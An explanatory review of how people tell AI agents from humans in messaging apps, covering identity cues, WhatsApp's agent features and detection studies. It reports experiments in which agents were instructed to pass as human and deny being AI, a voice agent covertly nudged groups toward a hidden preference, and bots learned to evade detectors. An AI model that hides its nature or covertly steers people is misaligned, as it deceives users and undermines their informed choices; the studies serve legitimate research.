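# Identity cues for AI agents in messaging channels shared with people

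## What identity cues are, and who controls them

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that sends messages and can carry out tasks for someone, such as booking a table or looking up an order. For some years, people mostly used such software in its own app or on its own website. Agents now also message people in the apps they use to talk to friends and colleagues, and their conversations appear in the same list, so users have to work out from the screen which correspondents are machines. An identity cue is anything in the interface from which a user can infer who or what a correspondent is, such as a name, a photo, a phone number, the word BOT beside a name, a check mark, or the part of the app where the conversation appears.

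A WhatsApp user in the autumn of 2026 might have three conversations at the top of their inbox that look much the same, each with a picture, a name, the latest message and a time. The first is with Ana, a friend the user also knows outside the app. It shows the name the user saved her under, a photo she picked and years of messages. The second is with a furniture shop that owes the user a sofa, and it has a business name, a logo, perhaps a check mark, and messages about delivery dates. The third is with Otto, an agent the user connected in September to look after a calendar. The user chose Otto's name and picture, and the thread contains its short, helpful replies.

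A shop is an awkward case because the same name and logo may stand for an employee at one time and for software at another. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, offers businesses an agent that answers their customers. Meta (2026) describes it as the "primary responder", which writes in the brand's voice and hands the conversation over to the business's own system when needed. The global rollout began in June, according to Hale's *Meta's AI Business Agent is a small and medium businesses guru* (2026). WABetaInfo's *Meta introduces AI Business Agent for WhatsApp worldwide* reports that a business can write every reply itself, approve replies that the AI has drafted, or let the agent answer, and can switch between these modes from the chat bar at any time.

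An agent's operator is the person or company that sets it up and decides how it presents itself. The shop is the operator of the agent that answers its customers. Otto's operator is its user, who therefore knows from the start what Otto is. When one member of a group brings in an agent, the other members may not know what it is. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (Borges and Gill, 2026) describes such a case. Borges built an agent, named it Liv, gave it an avatar and its own phone number, and put it into nine WhatsApp and Signal groups, where about fifteen to twenty people met it. Borges knew what Liv was, but the others had to rely on the cues and whatever Borges told them.

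Research on this subject often uses two older terms. A social bot is an automated social media account that interacts with people, either openly or while posing as a person. A userbot is an ordinary user account run by software. The platform does not label it as automated, so it looks like a person to the other members of a group chat. One account can be both, because "social bot" describes what an account does and "userbot" describes how the platform classifies it.

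### Keeping track of who is a machine

To keep track of an agent, a user has to notice that it is present, classify it as a machine, and remember this later. Users can fail at any of these steps, though designers tend to think mostly about classification.

The furniture shop shows how a customer can fail to notice an agent. Suppose the owner answers a customer all morning, then switches the agent on and goes home. The thread, name and logo stay the same. If nothing else on the screen changes, the customer has no reason to wonder who is writing, and so never tries to classify the writer. An agent that reads everything in a group but seldom posts is just as easy to miss. This can matter even if the agent never deceives anybody. Liv's design, for example, allowed it to keep the group's messages and images in a memory that belonged to one member.

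Someone in one of Liv's groups noticed the newcomer, couldn't tell from the name, picture and phone number who Liv was, and asked rather bluntly. Asking is a fairly good outcome. It is worse when a user sees a first name and a face, assumes the account belongs to a person, and doesn't ask.

Less noticeably, people can forget or never learn that they are talking to an agent. Two months after a group is told that its new member is an agent, the announcement may be thousands of messages up the thread, where people who joined later have never seen it. Otto's user typed in the name themselves but could still mistake Otto's row for a colleague's when tired. A recorded case from a Portuguese-speaking group is harder to interpret. A friend of Borges asked Liv, "why didn't you react to the photo of my son?" Borges and Gill take her to have been hurt, and to have held Liv to the standards of a human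 member. Her message alone doesn't show whether she had lost sight of what Liv was, knew and minded anyway, or was half joking.

A person can keep track of which correspondents are agents and still respond to them socially. Borges, who had written Liv's configuration, said, "She's a tool, I keep telling myself. She doesn't feel like one." Anyone who judges a channel by how warmly users write to its agents will therefore confuse what users believe about a correspondent with how they treat it.

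### Who sets a cue, and who can fake it

*Identity and Deception in the Virtual Community*, by Judith Donath of the MIT Media Lab, examines much of the same problem in an earlier medium, the Usenet discussion groups of the 1990s. The posting software automatically put the writer's account name in the header, but the writer composed the signature at the bottom and could sign as anyone. Readers could rely more on the header, but only for the information it contained. An address at whoi.edu, the Woods Hole oceanographic institute, lent authority to a posting about the sea, but the writer might be a prominent oceanographer or a temporary receptionist.

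A messaging app divides its cues in much the same way, among the platform, the operator and the user.

| Cue | Who sets it | What a misleading one takes |
|---|---|---|
| Name in the user's own contact list | The user | A false introduction, which the user then saves |
| Profile photo | Whoever holds the account | Uploading a different picture |
| Display name of a WhatsApp business | The business proposes it and Meta reviews it | Getting past the review |
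| Tone and speed of replies | The operator | A few lines of instructions to the model |
| Machine label, such as BOT | The platform, as a rule for accounts that it knows to be automated | Running the agent as a userbot, which has no label |
| Verification badge | The platform | Passing whatever check the platform makes |
| Placement in the list, a group or a separate screen | The platform sets the options; the operator or user picks one | Choosing the spot where users expect people |

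Business names are reviewed at registration, and Meta's *WhatsApp Business Platform* documentation requires a new review each time a business edits its display name. The business controls how the agent behaves under that name. WhatsApp tells businesses that they can teach the agent the right tone and control when it is active and how it represents them.

*Signals, cues and meaning* (Donath, 2011) defines a cue as anything people use to infer a hidden quality, and a signal as a cue that someone means as communication. The word BOT is a signal, while a long, tidy answer that arrives two seconds after the question, at four in the morning, is a cue that the operator may never have meant to give. A built-in delay would remove that cue.

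Some signals are hard to fake because producing them requires the quality they indicate. A stag has to be strong and healthy to carry massive horns, so a rival can judge its strength from them without fighting. Donath, drawing on the biologist Amotz Zahavi, calls these assessment signals. Conventional signals depend only on custom. Her example is a T-shirt that reads "Gold's Gym Powerlifter". A weak person can wear it as easily as a strong one, and if enough weak people do, it stops indicating strength.

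Most of what people put in an online profile is easy to fake. *Signals in Social Supernets* (Donath, 2007) points out that it is as easy to type 24 as 62 in the box for one's age. It is also as easy to give an agent the name Sarah and a photo of a smiling woman as to give it a serial number and a picture of a cog. Names and faces are therefore very weak evidence of what an agent is. Whether they change how people treat it is a separate question for experiments.

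A long, sensible exchange of messages used to show that the other party was human, because software couldn't sustain one. Language models now can. Such an exchange worked like the long interview that Donath contrasted with a résumé. Anyone can invent a career in a résumé, but an interview comes closer to an assessment signal because applicants need the knowledge in order to display it. Zuckerman (2008), in *Judith Donath*, reports on a talk in which she suggested telling real friends from spammers on the social network MySpace by looking at contact that takes more effort, such as writing comments on a profile rather than just adding a friend. An agent can write those comments with almost no effort, so they have become weaker evidence too.

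Most cues depend on enforcement. Anyone can buy a siren and speed through traffic with it, but drivers still pull over because society punishes those who do. Donath uses the siren to show how laws and social norms keep a conventional signal honest. Machine labels and reviewed business names are likewise only as reliable as the platform's checks and its willingness to remove accounts that cheat.

A label is therefore better evidence that an account is a bot than a missing label is that the account is a person. Few people want to pass for a bot, so users can usually believe a BOT label, but userbots are unlabeled just as people are. The more reliably a platform labels the agents it knows about, the more its users may come to assume that unmarked accounts are human, which is what a dishonest operator wants. A badge is also evidence only of what the platform checked.

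Users could test a correspondent they doubt, but testing can harm the tester. Biologists call this harm the "cost of probing." Donath illustrates it with someone who challenges the wearer of the powerlifter shirt to a fight and gets hurt if the wearer really is a powerlifter. Asking a new colleague whether they are a machine carries a milder version of that risk, which is one reason not to build a channel that depends on people asking.

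How reliable a channel's identity cues need to be depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Donath ended the 2008 talk by asking when people care whether someone is human. A customer who wants to know when the sofa will arrive may not care, as long as the date is right. Her 2011 draft gives an example where the stakes are higher, an online chat group for teenagers that adults have joined under false ages. Even a little deception there does great harm, both to the teenagers who trust the wrong person and to the honest members, who can no longer prove that they belong.

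### WhatsApp's test of third-party agents

Otto's row in the inbox comes from a real WhatsApp test that divides control in an unusual way. WABetaInfo, a site that tracks unreleased WhatsApp features, found it in an Android test version in early September 2026. Its article *WhatsApp is rolling out chats with third-party agents* (2026) explains that the user chooses the agent's name and profile photo in the app's settings. WhatsApp then generates an API key, a string of characters that the user pastes into the outside service where the agent runs. An account can have up to five agents, and each can talk to the user only in its own individual chat, not in groups or communities. An agent sees what the user writes in that chat but has no access to other conversations, contacts or media. WhatsApp uses the word "agent" more broadly than usual, since a simple bot that obeys fixed commands can be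 connected in the same way.

Here the user sets the cues that an outside company would normally choose. The vendor of a calendar service can't present its agent to Otto's user as Sarah, with a smiling face, unless the user chooses that name and picture. WABetaInfo expects the chosen name to make the agent easier to recognise in the chat list, and it surely will for someone who types "Calendar bot". But the procedure, as WABetaInfo describes it, doesn't require a name that identifies the contact as an agent. A user who picks a human name and face could later mistake the agent for a person, and so could anyone else who picks up the phone.

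The name and photo also don't guarantee who or what is sending the messages. A user can connect a new version of an agent under the old name, so WABetaInfo suggests renaming it to avoid confusion. A shared key is a more serious problem. WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp is rolling out chats with third-party agents on iOS* (2026) warns that the key gives full control over the agent and that users should never share it. Someone who got hold of Otto's key could presumably write to the user as Otto, under the name and photo that the user chose and has good reason to trust.

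WhatsApp makes the larger decisions, including the limit of five agents and the ban on using them in groups. As long as an agent can talk only to the person who set it up, nobody else has to notice it, classify it or remember it. Liv's groups had no such protection. WhatsApp also decides which chatbots to allow on the platform. Earlier in 2026, Meta changed its rules and shut out chatbots such as ChatGPT and Copilot, according to Sriram's *WhatsApp could soon have third party AI agents working for Android users* (2026). The new test surfaced days after the EU had forced Meta to reopen WhatsApp's programming interface to rival assistants, according to The News International's *WhatsApp beta to let you add up to 5 AI agents* (2026).

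Once the user has connected the agent, its conversation "looks like any other chat in the app", according to WABetaInfo. But disappearing messages don't work in agent chats, and WhatsApp warns that an AI's answers may be inaccurate. WhatsApp also doesn't count these chats as end-to-end encrypted (readable only by the people in the conversation), because a Meta service passes the messages to the agent's developer, who can read them. A user who forgets what Otto is could therefore also be wrong about who can read the conversation.

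The feature appeared in a test version of WhatsApp for iPhones on 22 September 2026. At that point very few people in selected countries had it, and WhatsApp had given no date for a general release.

### Why people respond socially to machines

A well-known line of research from the 1990s, called "computers are social actors", held that people respond socially to machines, which would make a mistaken cue matter more. Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and their colleagues argued that human brains evolved in a world where only living creatures showed rich social behaviour, so anything that sends social cues triggers social habits automatically. They distinguished this from anthropomorphism, which they regarded as a conscious, effortful belief that something non-human has human traits or feelings. On their account, a person can know that a computer has no feelings and still be polite to it. They also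 held that everyone responds this way and that experience with computers would not change it.

The founding experiment, published in 1994, tested politeness. People tend to rate an interviewer more kindly when the interviewer asks for the rating than when a third party does. Nass and colleagues replaced the interviewer with a computer that taught students some facts about American culture, tested them, and then praised its own teaching. Ten of the students rated the computer on that same machine, and another ten rated it on an identical machine in another room. The researchers removed nearly every human cue. The computer had no voice or face, and it called itself "this computer", never "I". Even so, the students who answered on the same machine rated it 5.6 on average, compared with 4.5 among those who had moved to the other room.

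Nobody repeated the experiment directly for almost thirty years. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, followed the original scripts with 132 participants at Radboud University in the Netherlands. Both groups gave the computer an average of 5.7. The original study had also found that ratings varied less among students who answered on the same machine, which was interpreted as a sign of white lies. Heyselaar did not find that difference either. The sample was planned to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so the study could have missed a small effect but was very unlikely to miss one as large as the 1994 result.

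This experiment has limitations, most of which Heyselaar raises. It was one experiment out of many in that tradition, and it used a modern computer in place of the original model. Participants in 2022 may also have assumed that the computers were connected, in which case moving next door would not have made them feel free to be frank. The averages fit that explanation fairly well, since both new groups scored close to the polite group of 1994 and well above the frank one. But comparing raw scores across three decades and two countries is unreliable, so I would not rely on it.

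Heyselaar's own explanation is that people may respond socially to a technology only while it is new to them, as computers that taught and praised were in the early 1990s. Some other findings fit this explanation. In one study, people who chatted with a bot for three weeks rated it less likeable and less believable with each conversation. The wider evidence is less clear. Heyselaar counts a 2003 text chatbot, which produced no social response, as familiar technology, and a 2005 voice-activated navigation system, which did produce one, as new. Such labels are easy to fit to the explanation when the results are already known.

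Borges and Gill interpret the same replication differently. They think the threshold for triggering social habits has risen, so a bare desktop computer no longer meets it, but an agent with a name, a phone number and a place among the user's friends still can. If novelty is the cause instead, people should respond less socially to agents in their inboxes as they get used to them, whatever the agents look like. If the threshold has risen, the response should last as long as agents keep the cues of a person, and designers could weaken it by removing some of those cues.

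Neither Borges and Gill's evidence nor Heyselaar's experiment can settle the matter. Borges and Gill drew on two months of one builder's experience and written answers from twelve acquaintances, with no comparison group and only one person coding the material. The computer in Heyselaar's experiment had no name or face and wasn't in anyone's contact list.

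## How well people spot an AI agent that nothing marks

Users mostly can't recognise an agent from the way it writes, so a channel can't rely on weak identity cues. Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that people who had just spent ten minutes working with an agent could barely tell it from a person (*Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*).

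The experiment's 786 participants were adults who take part in online research for pay. They worked in groups of three that included zero, one or two AI agents. Each group discussed one of three problems by text chat: ranking objects salvaged from a plane crash in the snow, deciding whether a self-driving car should kill its passenger or ten pedestrians, or inventing the plot of a film about AI. Everyone appeared under a plain first name such as Kevin. Beforehand, the researchers told participants only that they would work with other participants. Afterwards, each participant marked both teammates as human, AI or "not sure", which produced 1,572 judgments.

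The agents had no special training, only written instructions to pass as people. These required messages of 20 words or fewer, informal language, small spelling mistakes and no em dashes. The software checked the chat roughly every 25 seconds and posted about half the time, to make the rhythm look irregular. An agent asked whether it was an AI had to deflect with something like "lol, nope, just me here".

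### Measuring detection with d′

Of the 685 judgments about agents, 217 were "AI", a hit rate of 0.317. Of the 887 judgments about people, 245 were also "AI", a false alarm rate of 0.276. A hit rate means little by itself, because someone who calls everybody a machine catches every machine. The measure d′ ("d-prime") therefore sets one rate against the other:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

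The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A proportion of one half gives 0, and anything smaller gives a negative number. For this experiment,

d′ = z(217/685) − z(245/887) = −0.477 − (−0.594) = 0.117

A d′ of 0 means performance at chance. Someone who correctly identified 69 per cent of machines and mistook 31 per cent of people for machines would score about 1. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −0.007 to 0.257, so participants may have had a slight ability to detect agents or none. "Not sure" answers made up 16 per cent of the total and are included in the denominators of both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, but leaving them out changes d′ only slightly, to about 0.12.

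Participants were no better at detecting the agent on any one task than on the others, or when it was contrarian rather than supportive. Yan and colleagues also calculated a d′ for each participant and found no link with personality, education or a test of AI literacy. They conclude that almost everyone was equally poor at detecting the agent. That goes a little too far, because each person judged only two teammates, so the individual scores are mostly noise. A few participants could easily have been good at detection without it showing in their scores.

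Participants rated agents slightly less human than people, at 5.10 versus 5.40 on a seven-point scale, a statistically reliable difference. Their trust depended more on how the agents behaved, with supportive agents scoring 5.57, contrarian agents 4.87, and people 5.47.

### The useful cues and the ones people used

In groups of two people and one agent, the agent used fewer function words (small grammatical words such as "the" and "of"), a more varied vocabulary and a more positive tone than the people did. It also used more language that text-analysis software counts as conversational. A statistical model using such features identified the agent in 95.3 per cent of 149 groups, compared with the third expected from guessing. It did just as well without information about timing.

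When participants explained why they thought a teammate was AI, they mentioned fast replies, repetition, a scripted feel and disagreement. They were less likely to suspect slow repliers, but speed didn't reliably separate agents from people in the mixed groups. Across the whole sample, the agents were if anything slower. Participants also took chatty language as a sign of a person, although it was the strongest sign of an agent. The agents were probably chattier because they had been told to use casual language in at least 90 per cent of what they wrote.

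Advice on which cues to look for would be hard for users to follow, because people don't count function words while chatting. It would also soon be out of date, because the model learned from labelled examples of these particular agents, and an operator can change an agent's style by rewriting a few lines.

### Does it help to be looking for machines?

*Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) reports a much more encouraging accuracy of 0.721, though from only 17 human judges. Software put people and agents into rooms of four, under the names A, B, C and D, for three minutes of conversation on no set topic. Everyone then had to say which of the others were human.

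The finding that judges got the entire room right 72 per cent of the time is hard to interpret. Di Maio and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it named all the humans in the room and nobody else. With three others to judge, there are eight possible answers, so they give the chance level as 0.125. They also report a precision of 0.500 and a recall of 0.658. By their account, half of the participants whom the judges called human were human, and the judges found about two thirds of the humans present. It is hard to see how judges who got the entire room right that often could be wrong in half the cases where they named someone, unless many rooms contained no second human.

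The figures fit together better if accuracy counts each judgment of one participant separately. But then 0.721 isn't impressive, because a judge who never called anyone human would have scored the same. At a precision of exactly one half, the judges' "human" calls were right as often as they were wrong, so those calls neither raised nor lowered their accuracy.

The judges could still tell people from agents. On this second reading, they called about 66 per cent of the people and about 25 per cent of the agents human, which gives a d′ of roughly 1.1. The paper is inconsistent about whether precision and recall refer to "human" or "AI", but d′ is the same either way. This result really is higher than Yan and colleagues' 0.117, although the headline accuracy is a bad measure of the difference.

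One explanation is that the judges knew they were looking for machines and could use the conversation to test each other. Yan's participants were solving a problem and learned only afterwards that a teammate might have been AI.

The agents were also easier to spot. They ran on small, freely downloadable models with between 7 and about 20 billion parameters, which are far weaker than the models an operator can rent today. Within that range, size didn't help the agents pass as people. Judges were most accurate against the largest model (0.741) and least accurate against a 14-billion-parameter one (0.641), which also made the most spelling mistakes of the four. People's messages averaged 5.3 words. The agents' were more than three times as long on average, and the agents posted about three and a half times as many. Yan's instructions had removed these giveaways by limiting message length and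 planting errors, so much of the gap may come from how the agents behaved.

Expertise is a third possibility, since 13 of the 17 judges worked or studied in computing. Their accuracy was 0.728, compared with an average of 0.500 for the two judges from the humanities and social sciences, 0.667 for the one from medicine and 0.800 for the one from the physical sciences. Four judges from outside computing are too few to show whether a computing background matters.

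An experiment from November 2026 casts doubt on whether a warning is enough to help people spot an agent. For *AI-human hybrid conversations*, Chakraborty, You and Banerjee (2026) had 221 students discuss Thanksgiving memories in nine online threads over four days. Three threads were entirely human, and agents took part in the other six under the same kind of invented names as the students. All the students had read on the consent form that AI agents might participate. Asked in a questionnaire whether anyone in their discussion had been AI, 61 per cent of those in the human-only threads said yes, compared with 66 and 64 per cent in the threads with agents.

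If each thread is treated as one item to judge, these answers give a hit rate of about 0.65 and a false alarm rate of 0.61, so d′ is only about 0.11. Students often suspected an agent whether or not one was present. This isn't surprising, because each thread had about 24 students and one odd comment would be enough for a yes. Every group got the warning, so its effect on suspicion is unknown, but it clearly didn't let students tell which kind of thread they were in.

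Here too, the agents' style made little difference to how often students suspected AI. In three threads the agents mostly asked questions. In the other three they had invented personalities and told made-up personal stories, and 94 per cent of their comments used "I" or "my".

Watching a conversation from outside gives people little advantage in spotting an AI. In *The Collective Turing Test* (Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues, 2025), 203 people compared a real Reddit discussion with one that a language model had written about the same post. They knew that exactly one was human, and chose correctly 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They were right 66 per cent of the time when the model was GPT-4o and 56 per cent when it was Llama 3. For a choice between two options, d′ is √2 times z of the share correct. Their overall d′ was therefore about 0.4, between those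 of Yan's participants and the judges in the Turing Hotel.

Bouleimen and colleagues asked the 58 readers who got at least 80 per cent of their answers right how they did it. Most mentioned style, especially formal language, too much politeness and a lack of sarcasm and humour. Others noticed that the machine-written commenters agreed with each other too readily or explained too much. These observations are sensible, but they describe models that had almost no instructions on how to write. It is also unclear how skilled these 58 people were, because each reader made only about six judgments. If all the readers had been equally good, roughly a quarter would still have reached 80 per cent, and 29 per cent actually did.

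### Practice and exposure

People might get better at spotting unmarked agents as they meet more of them. Most of these experiments can't show whether they do, because they didn't follow the same people over time. Yan's participants had a single chat, and the students in the Thanksgiving threads answered the question once. The Turing Hotel judges could play several rounds, but Di Maio and colleagues don't report results by round. Bouleimen and colleagues varied the length of the threads, which is a kind of exposure, and found that longer threads didn't consistently help. Readers did better with eight comments than with one, but with sixteen they were close to chance again.

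Two other experiments looked at change over several days. Their results differed, probably because only one included feedback on whether people had been right.

La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues (2026), in *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*, analysed five days on an imitation social network with 225 human accounts and 80 social bots. The bots spread opinions on subjects such as a wealth tax. They had learned by trial and error when to post, like and follow without alerting an automatic detector. At the end of each day, participants listed the accounts they thought were bots. They could earn a bonus for accuracy but never found out which reports were correct.

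On the first day, the participants made only five reports, all of them wrong. They did better on the second day but didn't improve after that. By the end, 38 of the 80 bots remained unreported. Some participants may have looked at these accounts and judged them human, but many probably never looked, and more skill at classifying accounts wouldn't fix that.

Participants who directed more of their likes and follows at bots were better at identifying them, as were those whose posts got a larger share of their likes from bots. Being followed by bots made no difference. La Gatta and colleagues think active engagement teaches people what bots are like. That may be true, but people can only report accounts they have come across, so the same pattern could appear without any learning. Participants also did not improve from day to day, which counts against the learning explanation.

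*Detecting AI Impostors* (Schumacher, Rajarajan and colleagues, 2026) reports a more hopeful result from a game for middle-school children. Three children in the same room chatted on laptops with each other and with three agents, each impersonating one of the children. After every 100 seconds of chat, the children voted on whom to throw out. At the end, the screen showed who had been human. At a summer camp, children cast 79.3 per cent of their votes against agents on the first day and 86.7 per cent on the second, although by then the agents had more information about the children and copied their writing more closely.

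The improvement is uncertain. A simple comparison of the two days gives p = .10, so a difference this large would occur by chance alone about one time in ten. However, a more detailed analysis of 215 votes found a significant improvement. The rules also partly explain the high scores. At the start of a game, three of the five other players were agents, so a random vote had a 60 per cent chance of being right. Each child could also easily recognise the agent that was pretending to be them.

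The share of the children's messages that used information the agents lacked rose from 3.0 per cent on the first day to 15.4 per cent on the second. One child asked, "WHAT COLOR'S THE WALL?" Another asked how many people were in the chat, and found that an agent would answer six when only three were human. The children also planned their votes together more often. Schumacher and colleagues describe this as a shift from judging language to testing for shared context.

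This is a better strategy than looking for suspicious wording, because it doesn't depend on an agent writing badly. But it only works when people share knowledge that the agent can't have. Old friends have plenty of it, while a customer writing to a furniture shop has almost none. The strategy also helps less in a group chat if the agent can read the history, as Liv could. And the children were playing a game in which everyone expected such questions, whereas people in an ordinary chat don't expect them.

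Messaging apps are more like La Gatta's social network than the game, because users seldom find out whether they guessed right about a correspondent. Experience alone is therefore unlikely to make users much better at spotting unmarked agents.

### People mistaken for machines

A user who tries to spot agents without help will also suspect people. If 100 of a user's 1,000 correspondents were agents, and the user judged them as Yan's participants did, the user would suspect about 32 of the agents and about 248 of the 900 people. Only about 11 per cent of the suspects would be agents, compared with 10 per cent if the user had picked correspondents at random.

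Twitter users often accused each other of being bots well before today's language models. In *You are a Bot!*, Assenmacher, Fröhling and Wagner (2023) used a trained classifier to find more than 9 million such accusations in English-language replies from 2007 to 2022. The number rose steeply from around 2017. Calling someone a bot had largely become a way to deny that an opponent was human, so Assenmacher and colleagues warn against treating accusations as evidence of automation. They also cite earlier experiments by Wischnewski and colleagues, in which more experienced Twitter users were more inclined to think an account was a bot if it had opposing political views. Experience may therefore teach people to use the word as an insult rather than to recognise software.

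Public accusations are partly for show, so private checks are a useful comparison. Botometer, a free service from Indiana University, rated how automated a Twitter account looked on a scale from 0 to 1. In *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?*, Elmas (2026) studied over a million checks that members of the public made between September 2020 and June 2023. Only 16.5 per cent of the checked accounts scored 0.8 or more, which users conventionally read as bot-like, while 31.5 per cent scored 0.2 or less and looked clearly human.

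The accounts that people checked were older than average, posted more and had more followers. Many were political or promoted cryptocurrency. People didn't seem to react much to the best-known sign of a bot, a name ending in a long string of digits. About as many of the checked accounts had such names (9.6 per cent) as accounts in a comparison sample (8.8 per cent). People rarely suspected K-pop fans, who post a lot and often repeat themselves, though English-speaking users of the service may not have come across many of them.

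People tended to suspect accounts that argued, although arguing was not good evidence of automation. Elmas separately analysed cases where at least five people checked the same account on one day. Accounts that were mostly replying to others, usually in a long argument, had a median score of 0.48, the lowest for any kind of behaviour. Accounts that were mostly reposting others' messages had a median of 0.67. Yan's participants also mentioned disagreement when they took a teammate for AI, so blunt colleagues may be especially likely to be falsely accused.

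These figures don't give an error rate, because Botometer makes mistakes and people can check an account out of curiosity as well as suspicion. The largest burst of checks in the records was on the account of Elon Musk, Elmas's most famous case. On one day in August 2022, during his legal dispute with Twitter over bots, 217 people checked it.

A person accused of being an AI agent has few good ways to answer. Botometer let users correct its verdict and explain why. In about 88 per cent of the explanations for "human", users stated who someone was, for example that the account was their own or belonged to somebody they knew. Such a statement proves nothing in a chat, because an agent can make it too, and Yan's agents had instructions to do so.

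Suspicion is more reliable when several people share it independently. On La Gatta's network, 47 per cent of accounts with one report were bots, compared with 86 per cent of accounts with four. Elmas found a similar pattern on Twitter, where 28.3 per cent of the accounts that five or more people had checked in a single day had bot-like scores, compared with 16.5 per cent of all checked accounts. A platform can combine such reports about a public account or one that writes to many users, but a user in a private conversation has only their own judgment.

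## Where the agent appears: contact list, group, thread or separate screen

People can barely recognise an unmarked agent from its messages, so they need other cues. Placement is the first cue they get, because they see where a conversation is before they read it. Placement also determines who has to keep track of the agent. Only the person who opened a side panel has to do so there, but in a group every member does, including those who never wanted an agent.

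### A separate app or side panel

Few people will mistake an agent for a friend if it appears outside their chats with friends. Slack, a workplace messaging service, lets an agent open in a panel beside the channel the user is reading. Slack's developer guide, *Agent design*, sets the standard that users "should never have to question" whether they are dealing with a person or a machine. A panel reserved for agents nearly meets that standard by itself, whatever the agent is called.

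Johnson, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her*, tested how an agent's position changes the way people treat it. Eighteen pairs of friends, colleagues or partners held video calls with a voice agent called Lisa. Each pair did three tasks advising an imaginary school, with Lisa in a different place for each. At the "table", Lisa's picture was as prominent as the participants' and Lisa could speak up during a lull. At the edge, Lisa appeared smaller and could only raise a virtual hand until someone clicked a button to invite it in. In the third version, Lisa was absent from the call, but each participant could talk to it in a private room. All three versions used the same software, instructed to nudge the discussion towards a preference that the participants didn't know about.

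In the private room, people treated Lisa as a tool. They mostly agreed on what to ask before going in, often divided the questions among themselves, and reported back afterwards. If they disagreed with an answer, they simply left.

Problems began when participants returned from talking to Lisa privately. One pair had settled on cultural experiences for the course, visited Lisa separately, and returned talking about trade. In another pair, each participant privately asked Lisa for help persuading the other or refuting their argument. Participants who had started with strong views also said they watched for errors less in the private room than when Lisa was at the edge of the table.

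Johnson and colleagues conclude that the agent's influence in the private rooms went unnoticed, but they base this on their reading of the recordings. Participants' ratings of how far Lisa had swayed the final decision didn't differ reliably between the three versions. This result is consistent with hidden influence in the private room, but also with no difference in influence between the versions.

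A separate screen identifies the agent only to the person looking at it. A colleague who hears Lisa's idea from a human has no cue that a machine was involved. Johnson and colleagues suggest showing the rest of the group some trace of these private consultations, though that would reduce the privacy that makes a panel attractive.

A more ordinary weakness of separate apps is that people have to remember to open them. A friend of Borges told Borges and Gill that generic AI tools "all lose because they're not on WhatsApp".

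### A private chat in the inbox

An agent in the inbox can message its user first. Borges forwarded emails about bills to Liv, which sent WhatsApp reminders before the bills fell due. A chatbot in a browser could have stored the due dates but could not have contacted Borges.

The contact-list row itself shows only that the user has some dealings with whoever is behind it, whether that is Otto, Ana or the furniture shop. Borges and Gill point out that people scroll past an agent's entry and open it exactly as they do a friend's. On first seeing Liv in the contact list, Borges thought, "oh, she's here now. Among my people."

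The danger is smaller for a user who set the agent up, as in WhatsApp's test of third-party agents, than for the furniture shop's customer, who had no part in setting it up. Users who set up an agent mainly need help remembering what it is, and its style can make that harder. Slack tells developers that agents can be more conversational in direct messages than in channels, so an agent may sound most like a friend in direct messages, where it also looks most like one.

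Agents that serve a group can also message its members individually. In *How Should the Agent Communicate to the Group?*, Do, Kong and colleagues compared ways for an agent to draw quiet members into a discussion, in an experiment with 42 groups. Private messages to a named person worked best, and participants preferred them. These messages avoid prompting people in public, but the rest of the group sees a quiet member start talking without knowing that an agent suggested it.

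### A reply in a thread

A Slack thread is attached to a single message, and readers click to open it. Slack asks developers to put agents' replies in threads so that they don't flood the channel. The request usually appears at the top of the thread, so a reader can also see who called the agent and why. Inbox rows and standalone group messages don't show this.

Keeping the agent in threads can also hide it from people who read only the main channel, who may not know that it is there or that it can read what they write. Anyone who follows a link into the middle of a long thread also misses the request at the top. For coding tasks, Slack recommends using a separate channel for each job and posting a short summary in the original thread at the end, which leaves a record where people first met the agent. Slack recommends threads to reduce noise, and cites no test of whether they help anyone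 recognise an agent.

### A full member of the group

Some operators want an agent to join the conversation like anybody else. *Controlling AI Agent Participation in Group Conversations* (2025) describes Koala, an agent that Houde, Brimijoin and colleagues built at IBM. It appeared to users as "just another participant" in a Slack channel, apart from an APP tag. Small groups of IBM employees brainstormed without Koala, with a version that answered only when addressed, and with a version that decided when to contribute. They preferred brainstorming with Koala to brainstorming without it and liked its ideas, but felt overwhelmed and interrupted by the version that spoke unasked.

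Deciding when to speak in a group is hard for software. The proactive Koala drafted a reply to a message, and the language model then scored how much the reply would add. The model could not reliably tell whom people were addressing, so Houde and colleagues added fixed rules. Koala had to answer any message containing its name and stay quiet in some other cases, such as when a message named another participant.

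Houde and colleagues invited the participants back for a second study to try a newer version of the agent with a settings panel. Participants found it more timely and better at keeping to the topic, and they found the controls very useful but wanted more of them. The researchers used both studies to draw up a list of design choices, which covers when, what and where an agent responds, and who may change those settings. Access to the settings is especially important in a group, because a control that only the operator can reach doesn't help the other members.

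Operators have good reason to want an agent in the group conversation. In *Group Brainstorming with an AI Agent* (Muller, Houde et al., 2024), eighteen colleagues brainstormed with an agent over six sessions. Ideas that both people and the agent had shaped were more likely to be among those the group judged best.

People also tend to be polite to an agent that has a seat in the group. Johnson's participants knew that Lisa was software, and one called it "auxiliary", but they rarely ignored it for long. When it raised its hand, they finished their thought and then invited it to speak. They also turned to it during lulls, or to check a decision they had already agreed on. One participant thought of Lisa as a "third coworker". Each invitation gave the agent another chance to push its hidden preference.

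Participants said that because their human partner was watching, they challenged Lisa more politely than they would have in private.

The button at the edge of the table didn't help much. Most pairs invited Lisa in earlier than they had meant to, often because they were curious about the raised hand. Most then left it at the table for the rest of the discussion, even when visibly frustrated. Sending it away took one click but could start an argument with the other person ("Why'd you kick her out?"). Yet participants ranked this version first most often. Designers who give a group a mute button should expect people to like having it but rarely use it.

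Lisa was easier to challenge when it was in front of both people. When one participant questioned the agent, the other often joined in. When Lisa took one person's side, that person often stepped in to make room for the other's ideas.

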